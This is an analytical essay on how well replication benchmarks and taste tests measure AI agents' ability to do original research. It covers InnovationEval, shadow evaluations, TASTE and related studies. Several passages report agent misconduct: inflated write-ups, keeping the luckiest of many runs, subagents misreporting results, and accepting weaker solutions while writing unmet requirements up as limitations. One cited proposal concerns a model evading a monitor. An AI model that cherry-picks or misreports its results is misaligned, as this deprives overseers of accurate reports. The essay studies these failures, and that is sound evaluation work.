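The left side is the agent's whole shortfall when it works alone. The first term on the right is the part that disappears when it gets the paper, and the second is the part that remains. If execution were trivial, *P* would be 1 and the last term would be 0. Fable 5 made no improvement without the paper, so its *N* is about 0. If its *P* were 0.9, the missing idea would account for 0.9 of its shortfall and execution for only 0.1. If *P* were 0.3, execution would account for 0.7. Any shortfall that remains when the agent has the paper therefore refutes the claim that execution is trivial, but only a large one would show that execution is harder than finding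 the idea.

An agent can understand the idea behind SDPO and still get poor results from it. Hübotter and colleagues found that training was much more stable after two changes. One keeps the teacher from changing too quickly as the student learns, and the other uses a different measure of how far their predictions differ. An agent that implements only the central formula might find that training is unstable and conclude that the method doesn't work. The paper describes both changes, but the agent still has to recognise that they matter, choose suitable settings and make everything work with the code it received.

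However, the agent in the supplied-paper condition was still supposed to beat the existing method with a new technique, so this was not an ordinary replication task. That instruction may have encouraged it to alter SDPO when it should have copied it faithfully, which could explain part of the shortfall. A cleaner test would ask one copy of the model to reproduce SDPO exactly and another to invent a technique without the paper.

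The result confirms that replication scores measure something difficult, which makes them more meaningful in one respect. An agent that cannot get a method to work from a full description is also unlikely to get its own ideas to work. But an agent that masters execution may still not have good ideas. In the speedrun, the strongest agents were already good at running experiments, yet their ideas still resembled those in the literature.

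### Evidence that human ideas may not help

In a study of AI safety training, by contrast, agents that started from human researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started without them. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery, and measured the results on public benchmarks. The best of the agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

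This counts against the view that agents always depend on people for ideas. On a problem with clear scores and experiments that take about half an hour, agents can try many approaches and keep the best, so a person's first suggestion adds little. But the human ideas in this study took at most a day's work. SDPO, by contrast, had already been through a full research project and shown a large gain. An agent given a published method also benefits from the testing behind it, which may help much more than the idea alone.

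### One target method

InnovationEval has so far used a single target, which Epoch AI chose because it had succeeded. Many research teams were presumably trying to improve post-training at the time, and most would not have found anything as good. Suppose only 1 in 20 teams with a similar budget would have made a discovery of that size. Two agents as capable as the average team would then have about a 90 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.95) of both failing. We should therefore expect Sol and Fable 5 to have failed even if agents had reached the level of an ordinary research team.

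This objection does not apply to the run with the supplied paper. Discovery involves luck, but a competent team with the SDPO paper and enough computing time should usually come close to its results. The failure with the paper is therefore better evidence of an agent's present abilities than the failure without it. The inflated write-ups are also useful evidence, since honest reporting does not depend on luck.

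With only one target, we also can't tell whether SDPO is unusually hard to find or implement. An agent might do well with a new optimizer and badly with a new way of assigning credit. A better estimate would need perhaps 20 recent methods from different areas, several runs of each model on each method, and human teams working under the same conditions. Epoch AI plans to expand the test and repeat it. It will need new targets each time, because newer models will have been trained on text about the old ones. The results may also change quickly, as Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

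In both the speedrun and InnovationEval, the testers chose the problem and gave the agent a number to improve, so adding more targets of the same kind would still leave out part of original research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises most existing tests for using only narrow tasks like these, with easily checked results. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions of unpublished papers and found that agents face a different problem when they have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

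## Shadow evaluations: agents given the question but not the paper

In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent gets the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer. Kirgis and colleagues introduced the method in August 2026. Because the findings are not yet public, the agent can't have learned them in training and can't look them up. The agent also has no score to improve, although people still choose its question.

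Most earlier tests of open-ended research involved submitting AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak test because reviewing involves so much luck. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If 20 weak papers each have a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. Authors who have spent months on a question are less likely to mistake weak work on it for good work.

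### Two questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, co-written by David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, is about language models' *personas*, stable patterns of behaviour such as being cheerful or cautious. Developers can strengthen a trait by training a model on examples of it, which changes the model's internal numbers, or weights. The agent had to find out whether these changes act like directions on a map, so that developers could measure and combine them. It also had to test whether they affect some behaviour the training had not targeted.

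The second paper, led by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, concerns models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables. Given a hospital's past records, such a model could predict outcomes for new patients without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy may drop without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change without reducing accuracy. The alarm also had to rely on a distinctive feature of this kind of model.

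The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at a promising approach. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of credit for its own running costs, further credit for graphics processors, full internet access, and five days, later extended to six. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it running). It could check its spending and remaining time at any point, delegate work to other agents, and get feedback on drafts from a separate reviewer agent and three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened only to fix a fault in the scaffold, grant the extra day and ask for a more readable draft.

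### Working experiments, rejected papers

The authors graded the results on the conference's own scales and rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
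| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Yet the agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the project's collaborators. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed them beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix.

The collaborators were better at predicting the rejections. Their median estimate of the chance that graders would at least weakly accept a paper was 30 per cent. When asked what would cause a failure, seven of the twelve named creativity and judgement, and only one named execution.

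The agents' experiments ran, but some were poor tests. The Personas agent trained models on text that expressed a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a related list. Africa objected that this could be circular, because training on cheerful text makes a model use cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. The TabPFN agent wrote its own version of D3M, a rival alarm, although the original code was public. Nguyen asked for a comparison of the two versions. This original research project therefore included a small replication task, and the agent had not shown that its replication was faithful.

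The agents did fairly well at finding a hypothesis, a step whose difficulty sceptics of replication scores often stress. Both graders found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Africa also found one of the results interesting: a model could pick up the style of a badly behaved one without giving harmful answers. The agents had most trouble later, when they had to decide what to do about disappointing results.

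### The TabPFN run from start to finish

The TabPFN agent tested six approaches to the alarm on artificial changes to the data and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It kept exploring into the second day, but settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. The agent claimed that the model's internal signals offered no advantage for building an alarm.

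A failed test justifies dropping an idea only if the test would probably have succeeded had the idea been good. Suppose an idea has a 40 per cent chance of being sound. A large experiment would confirm a sound idea 90 per cent of the time, a small one only 30 per cent of the time, and either would wrongly confirm an unsound idea 5 per cent of the time. If the large experiment fails, the chance that the idea is sound drops to

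(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 7 per cent

If the small one fails, the chance is still

(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 33 per cent

A negative result from an *underpowered* experiment, one too small to reliably detect a real effect, leaves an idea almost as promising as before. Both agents relied on such experiments. They also tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

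Once it had chosen the negative result, the TabPFN agent worked competently. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory. It sent its first draft to a panel of AI reviewers and revised it over ten rounds, each ending in a recommendation of weak rejection. When a check on a second model seemed to overturn the main finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.

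The agent declared its work finished 3.5 hours before the deadline. After receiving an extra day, it submitted a final draft two hours before the new deadline, and its own reviewer again gave the draft a weak rejection. It left 59 per cent of its credit, about $1,770, unspent.

The paper offered a general-purpose alarm that used only the model's predictions. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes but 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought the alarm largely repeated earlier researchers' methods. He also saw a "proof by example" fallacy in the paper's conclusion that no signal could work because a few had failed.

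The Personas run went much the same way. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A fair comparison with a rival method later overturned the agent's main claim. The agent spent just over a third of its credit.

### Criticism that the agents could not use

Both agents had received most of the criticism they needed. The TabPFN agent's reviewer wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's main objection. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa noted that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

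An agent can therefore have an accurate description of a flaw and still not know what to do about it. Setting priorities was part of the difficulty, because the reviewer listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones. Nobody knows how good the reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, but it rejected every draft and may reject everything.

Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this tool on 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. The tool favoured accepting 76 per cent of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52 per cent of those it had rejected, so a favourable review from it is weak evidence of quality.

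Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent experiments. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case. In InnovationEval, by contrast, Owen and Bye found agents keeping the luckiest of many runs.

### Which failures replication would reveal

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. The table gives an example of each and an assessment of whether an agent with the same weakness would lose marks on a replication task.

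| Failure | Example from the runs | Would replication reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what counts as good research | Treating a few failed small tests as a publishable finding | Hardly: the paper provides the claim and the results to aim for |
| Uncreative response to a flawed design | Adding caveats when a reviewer objects to the data | Partly: the agent may need to redesign an experiment, but never the project |
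| Weak backtracking | Never restarting after repeated rejections | Only on a small scale, such as giving up a faulty piece of code |
| Poor awareness of resources | Leaving more than half the credit unspent | Yes |
| Instruction drift, or gradually ignoring the rules | Exceeding the page limit and cutting exploration short | Yes, if the task is long enough |

Agents had already used their resources poorly in earlier replication tests. Many stopped early on PaperBench, and GPT-5.5's instructions for the Replica tasks included a complaint about unused time. Training on replication might well correct this fault. That would have helped here too, because agents that used their whole budget could have run larger tests.

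The other three failures are harder to see in replication because the paper supplies a hypothesis, a standard of success and a stopping point. Suppose the TabPFN agent had been replicating a paper that reported a working alarm. It would have known that an alarm was possible and which signals to use, so six failed attempts would have led it to look for bugs. It would have known from the published accuracy that 0.60 was too low, and it could have stopped once it matched that figure. It might have produced a good replication despite having the same weaknesses.

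Some habits may help in replication but do harm in original research. An agent that keeps making small repairs and never questions the project will do well when the project is sound, as a published one usually is. In the TabPFN run, the same habit led to ten rounds of revision on a paper that needed a fresh start. Replication scores cannot show whether an agent would know when to start again.

### Two papers and graders who knew

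Kirgis and colleagues admit that two papers are a very small sample, but they point out that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilot runs and a repeat with another model. However, all five runs used the same two questions, so this consistency is weak evidence about other kinds of research. Incremental projects, for example, may need less creativity.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a review. Critics would expect this sort of bias. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and one of them co-wrote the TabPFN paper.

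Kirgis and colleagues answer that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews and other materials for outsiders to check. Their best defence is that the agents' own reviewers, which had no competing paper, raised many of the same objections. Bias might have lowered a score from 3 to 2, but it cannot explain flaws in the agents' methods, such as one agent's use of a count of cheerful words to test cheerfulness.

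The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. Kirgis and colleagues did not ask other researchers to answer the questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. Most papers by people are rejected too, since ICLR accepts about 32 per cent of submissions, according to Zhang and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the graders objected mainly to bad choices, which more time would not have fixed. This reply is persuasive about the agents' failure to start again, but less so about their overall scores, because capable people might also have produced a weak paper in six days.

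### Scaffolds and newer models

A poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the papers from the two runs were similarly poor. The run with more restarts did receive the lower score, but two runs are too few to establish a pattern.

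Kirgis and colleagues respond mainly by repeating the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset with natural changes, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still underpowered and it made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses, which left too little to test a promising one properly. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from Nguyen for this paper, so the comparison rests on their own reading of it.

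A larger study found the same failures across systems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight combinations of model and scaffold 100 research problems without the published methods or answers. Across 800 runs, agents repeatedly failed to check their conclusions against their evidence and revise them. Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the scaffolds, but their design can't separate the two because six of the eight models ran in the same scaffold and no model ran in more than one.

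The objection about newer models is stronger, because Opus 4.8 was no longer among the best models by late 2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its AI research abilities. The most useful evidence on newer models comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted each follow-up with no time limit. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, the direction to pursue and the conditions for success.

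None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, but three of the newer models produced some that passed every integrity check. GPT-6 Astra did so on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four. None of the papers from the other six agents, including Opus 5, Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8, passed every check. Opus 4.8 had been honest in the shadow evaluations, and its worse result here may be partly due to strict marking, since a single mismatch between paper and code was enough to fail.

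Strict marking also makes the overall result look worse than it is. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, which is a serious fault but not a failure of research judgement. If passing required meeting only 90 per cent of the scientists' conditions for success, Astra would have passed on four of 15 papers. Astra also graded the submissions, including its own.

The scientists in these tasks supplied both a direction and a standard of success, but agents still stopped too early. In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected, the agent identified an unmet requirement but wrote it up as a limitation or accepted a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method did worse than the existing one on all three materials it was supposed to transfer to, but began writing the paper anyway. Agents can therefore backtrack poorly even when given a clear standard,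 which is some evidence against explaining the shadow evaluations purely by the missing standard. It also means that a demanding enough replication task might reveal more of this weakness than the usual ones do.

The latest models still fall short on research-related work outside these tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks from the organization's own work. The failures of Opus 4.8 are therefore less likely to have disappeared in newer models, but only a new shadow evaluation could show how much they have decreased.

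### A society of 936 agents

Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 coauthors released much broader evidence on 19 November 2026 in a preprint called *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat system and wrote 936 studies. People provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

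The agents were good at checking claims. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Agents that recalculated headline findings from saved files reproduced every claim they tested.

Agents did much worse when they could only read. One laboratory founded a journal whose referees were agents that judged papers from the text alone. These referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and by 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees had judged poorly which objections mattered, much as the reviewers in the shadow evaluations had mixed fatal flaws with small ones.

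Interpretation was also weak. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68 per cent treated this as proof that there was no effect. The TabPFN agent made the same mistake, so its error was probably not limited to one question or scaffold.

Two comparisons with human work provide evidence on new ideas. In the first, two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with similar human preprints without being told who had written them. The agent studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty on a 10-point scale. These scores deserve little weight because the models judged only the text. The same project tested 21 text-only judging set-ups, and all of them failed a simple check using papers with scrambled words.

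The second comparison covered *continual learning*, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It included 125 agent studies and 166 human papers accepted at major conferences.

| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

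Most of the agents' studies identified a problem in a test the agents built themselves and offered no solution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise reports that AI agents introduced far fewer novel concepts and still needed human guidance.

Part of the gap in the table comes from selection. Conferences favour papers with new methods that work, and only the human papers had passed that filter. Laboratories also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, which removed one reason to keep looking for a fix. A fairer comparison would use all the human projects begun on the topic, including abandoned ones. But selection would have to be extreme to produce the whole difference between 20 and 90 per cent.

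Counting new methods in finished papers also cannot show whether an agent abandoned a good idea or never had one. The agents in the shadow evaluations began with hypotheses that experts respected and abandoned them after weak tests. Some of the 936 agents may have done the same.

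## Tests of choosing and judging research ideas apart from carrying them out

One way to find out whether agents lack good ideas or carry them out badly is to test their judgement without having them run experiments. A model might pick the best of several research ideas or propose the next step in a half-finished project. If such tests worked, they could cover the part of research that replication tasks leave out.

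Choosing a research project can commit a team for months, while choosing what to try after a failed run may commit it for an afternoon. Both decisions take research taste, but replication tasks exercise only the smaller kind.

### TastyBench: predicting citations

TastyBench, which Parv Mahajan and two co-authors published in 2025, treats a good idea as one that other researchers quickly build on. Its measure is *citation velocity*, the rate at which a paper gains citations:

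V = d*C*/d*t*

Here *C* is the number of citations so far and *t* is time. A paper with 30 citations after five months, 60 after ten and 90 after fifteen has a velocity of 6 citations a month.

Mahajan and his co-authors began with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed better training algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. A language model condensed each abstract into a paragraph about the method, without the results. The model under test then compared the methods two at a time, and its choices produced a ranking. Its score was the correlation between this ranking and a ranking by how quickly the papers gained citations.

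Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, even when told that only citations mattered. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results. Mahajan and his co-authors concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste. They did not go as far as calling it worse than human taste, because they consider citation velocity a flawed measure.

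Its main flaw is that citations depend on much besides the idea, such as well-known authors, free code and good timing. A model that sees only a description of the method can't take these into account, so even one that judged ideas perfectly would get a correlation well below 1. All 38 papers had also collected at least 20 citations, so the models never had to tell a promising idea from a hopeless one. With so few papers, a model that guessed could easily get a correlation of 0.3 or -0.3.

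### TASTE: choosing between safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton used researchers' preferences instead of citations. They started from 93 project proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's AI safety fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have led to these projects, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of them. One proposal was to test whether a model trying to evade a monitoring system gains anything from details it can observe while running inside that system, such as delays.

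Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement came from error, as one of the two had misread the proposal in 17 per cent of cases. But in 23 per cent they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Where experts' preferences differ in this way, there is no shared expert preference for a model to match.

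Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clear cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which the scores of other researchers favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any of the other 18 models from guessing, and even Fable 5's score is less impressive than it looks. The standard error of a guesser's score on 92 pairs is

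√(0.5 × 0.5/92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

Among 19 independent guessers, the best would typically score about 1.8 standard errors above 50 per cent and the worst about as far below it, or from roughly 40 to 60 per cent. The models' scores ranged from about 41 to 60 per cent. Luck could therefore account for nearly all the differences between models, although this calculation is rough because many pairs share a proposal and similar models make similar mistakes.

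The evidence that Fable 5 has some judgement is better. When it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent, and from 46 to 58 per cent in a harder version of the test where it saw one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions.

Some of the low scores may have little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. Examples of the researchers' choices helped some models, but they often inferred from these which techniques particular researchers liked. A higher score on TASTE could therefore come from better reading, or from knowing the judges' preferences, without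 any better sense of which projects are worth doing.

The most serious weakness is that nobody carried out the proposals. A model scores well by agreeing with ten researchers about which proposals sound worthwhile, and the researchers could be wrong.

### Choosing the next step at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself* describes a test of smaller decisions. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had started on what turned out to be a detour. It gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's.

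Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Each figure has a standard error of just over 4 points, so the improvement is probably real.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so an equally skilled colleague would also have won more than half the time. The result therefore does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, and reports in a footnote that the models won only about 20 per cent of the time at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong.

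The two results can be combined. Let *d* be the share of decisions that lead to detours, and suppose that all the others are strong and that the 20 per cent applies to Mythos Preview. The model and the researcher would then do equally well overall if

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) = 0.5

which gives *d* ≈ 0.68. Mythos Preview would have the better judgement overall only if researchers went off course in more than two-thirds of their decisions, which seems unlikely for experienced people.

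The main weakness is again that nobody tried the model's proposed step. The judge knew the result of the researcher's step but could only guess the result of the model's. A proposal that avoids the known mistake looks good in hindsight, even if it would have led to a different mistake. A model may also be a poor judge of unusual ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models' reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews.

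Anthropic argues that daily research work is largely a chain of such decisions. But in all these sessions, a person had already decided which problem was worth solving.

### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) made the missing comparison between how good an idea looks and how well it turns out. It used ideas for new ways of prompting language models from an earlier study, in which experts in natural language processing had written some and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. Reviewers who saw only the written ideas had rated the agent's more highly.

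Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 from the agent, to 43 researchers, who did not know the source of their idea. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

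The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

| Rating | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four ratings before execution and lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more on each rating. The differences after execution are not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the AI ideas' lower final scores could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the agent's early lead disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse than the experts'.

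Careless execution of the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave both groups of projects the same average mark for code quality and almost the same mark for faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers carrying out AI ideas spent fewer hours on them, an average of 94 compared with 113 for the other group, but they were somewhat more familiar with their topics.

A better explanation is that the first reviewers had to assume the methods would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers who had the results could see that some methods barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost never mentioned.

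The study is small and covers only prompting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the best models. Newer models may well have better ideas. But the study also casts doubt on tests that rate ideas before anyone carries them out, which are still in use. For both human and AI ideas, ratings before execution mostly correlated only weakly with ratings afterwards, and for the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. TASTE relies on experts' opinions of proposals that nobody has carried out, so a model could match those opinions perfectly and still be poor at picking projects that succeed. Discussion and the removal of close calls may have made the opinions in TASTE more reliable, but confirming this would require carrying out some of the proposals.

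### Whether ideas and execution can be separated

In one sense, Si and colleagues separated ideas from execution by randomly assigning the ideas to other people to carry out. This let them compare the two sources of ideas without the inventors' skill affecting the results. An idea makes its own contribution to a project's success, which an experiment can measure.

They could not find out how good an idea was without carrying it out. The order of the two groups reversed on every rating after execution, whereas competent execution would have left it much the same if an idea's quality were a fixed property that experts could judge from a proposal. Much of an idea's value depends on whether it works, how much it costs and what the results explain, and a written proposal contains little of this information.

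Proposing a good idea also takes some knowledge of execution. Both the experts and the agent had to propose projects that would fit into three months, and the experts were better at this. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to judge a model's output, and the researchers replaced them with automatic grading to save time and money. One of these ideas had models play roles from different cultures, with native speakers rating the answers. The first reviewers were excited about it in large part because of the native speakers. Without them, a later reviewer could not tell whether the answers had really improved. The AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the experts' when Si and colleagues left out all six, so poor planning of this kind explains only a small part of the gap.

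The same thing could have happened in the night-picture project. Suppose one team member suggests training on grey pictures and another suggests infrared photographs. Infrared sounds more original on paper, but someone who has assembled such a collection before would not propose it, because they know that hardly any infrared photographs exist for most of the animals.

Like Faraday's results, this finding suggests that practice at carrying out plans can help an agent make them. An agent that has replicated many papers may learn which experiments are feasible and which effects tend to vanish, and so propose better projects. The finding also makes the gap in replication tests harder to fill, because testing ideas separately on paper leaves out much of what makes an idea good.

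Fast execution may also make up for ordinary ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic published an AI safety training experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Training methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of agents, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses, closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the score. The agents may have had better ideas than the researchers or may have tried many more, and we cannot tell which from the final score.

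### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which requires both judgement and execution. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. The agent in Si and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, although it used a much older model.

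GPT-6 Astra also drew a false conclusion from a small engineering error in a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Replication and taste scores would probably not reveal this weakness. In a replication task, Astra would have seen from the published figures that something was wrong, and a test like TASTE would have given it no experiment to misread. Spotting the fault without published figures takes both knowledge of the code and a sense of what is plausible.

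Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Reusing existing ideas is a weakness in generating new ones, but the reliance on first attempts is harder to classify, because an agent able to recognise a better approach might stop before finding one.

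These tasks come from a single organisation, and some, such as graphic design, are not research, so the overall scores are a poor measure of research taste. The individual mistakes are more useful because they show what can go wrong between having an idea and reporting a result.

### Adding a replication score to a taste score

Adding a score for choosing ideas to a score for carrying them out can mislead a forecaster about research ability, because strength in one can hide weakness in the other. Suppose one agent carries out 90 per cent of projects successfully but picks a worthwhile one only 10 per cent of the time, while another manages 50 per cent on both. Both totals are 100, but if a project needs a worthwhile question and successful execution, the first agent succeeds in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of its projects and the second in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent.

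Multiplying the two scores is better, but they still come from different projects. A replication score measures how often an agent can carry out described methods that are known to work. If an agent succeeds with 80 per cent of these and picks a sound idea 70 per cent of the time, multiplying gives 56 per cent. But if it can carry out only half of its own sound ideas, because nobody has written instructions for them, the figure falls to 35 per cent. If it also misreads a quarter of its successful results, the figure falls to about 26 per cent. Neither test measures these last two losses, or whether an agent can tell when to abandon a whole project, a judgement the agents in the shadow evaluations made badly.

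A combination of taste and replication scores might still predict the quality of agents' original work. To find out, researchers would have to check whether it does so better than replication scores alone for the same agents. Current taste tests are unlikely to add much. Most models score close to chance on TASTE, so including those scores would mainly add noise.

A more direct approach would extend Si and colleagues' experiment, in which people carried out both human and AI ideas. Agents could carry out the same ideas under the same rules and with the same reviewers, which would complete the four combinations of who proposes an idea and who carries it out. The table shows invented average ratings for such a study.

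| | People carry it out | Agents carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas | 4.5 | ? |

Scores drop by half a point when people carry out AI ideas instead of human ones, and by one point when agents instead of people carry out human ideas. If ideas and execution contributed separately, projects done entirely by agents would score 5.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 3.5. A score of 2.5 would mean that the two weaknesses made each other worse, perhaps because agents can't repair their own flawed plans as people can. A score of 4.5 would mean that agents were better at carrying out their own ideas, perhaps because they choose ones that suit their skills. Replication mainly tests how well agents carry out human ideas, while original research by agents combines AI ideas with agent execution, which has not been scored.

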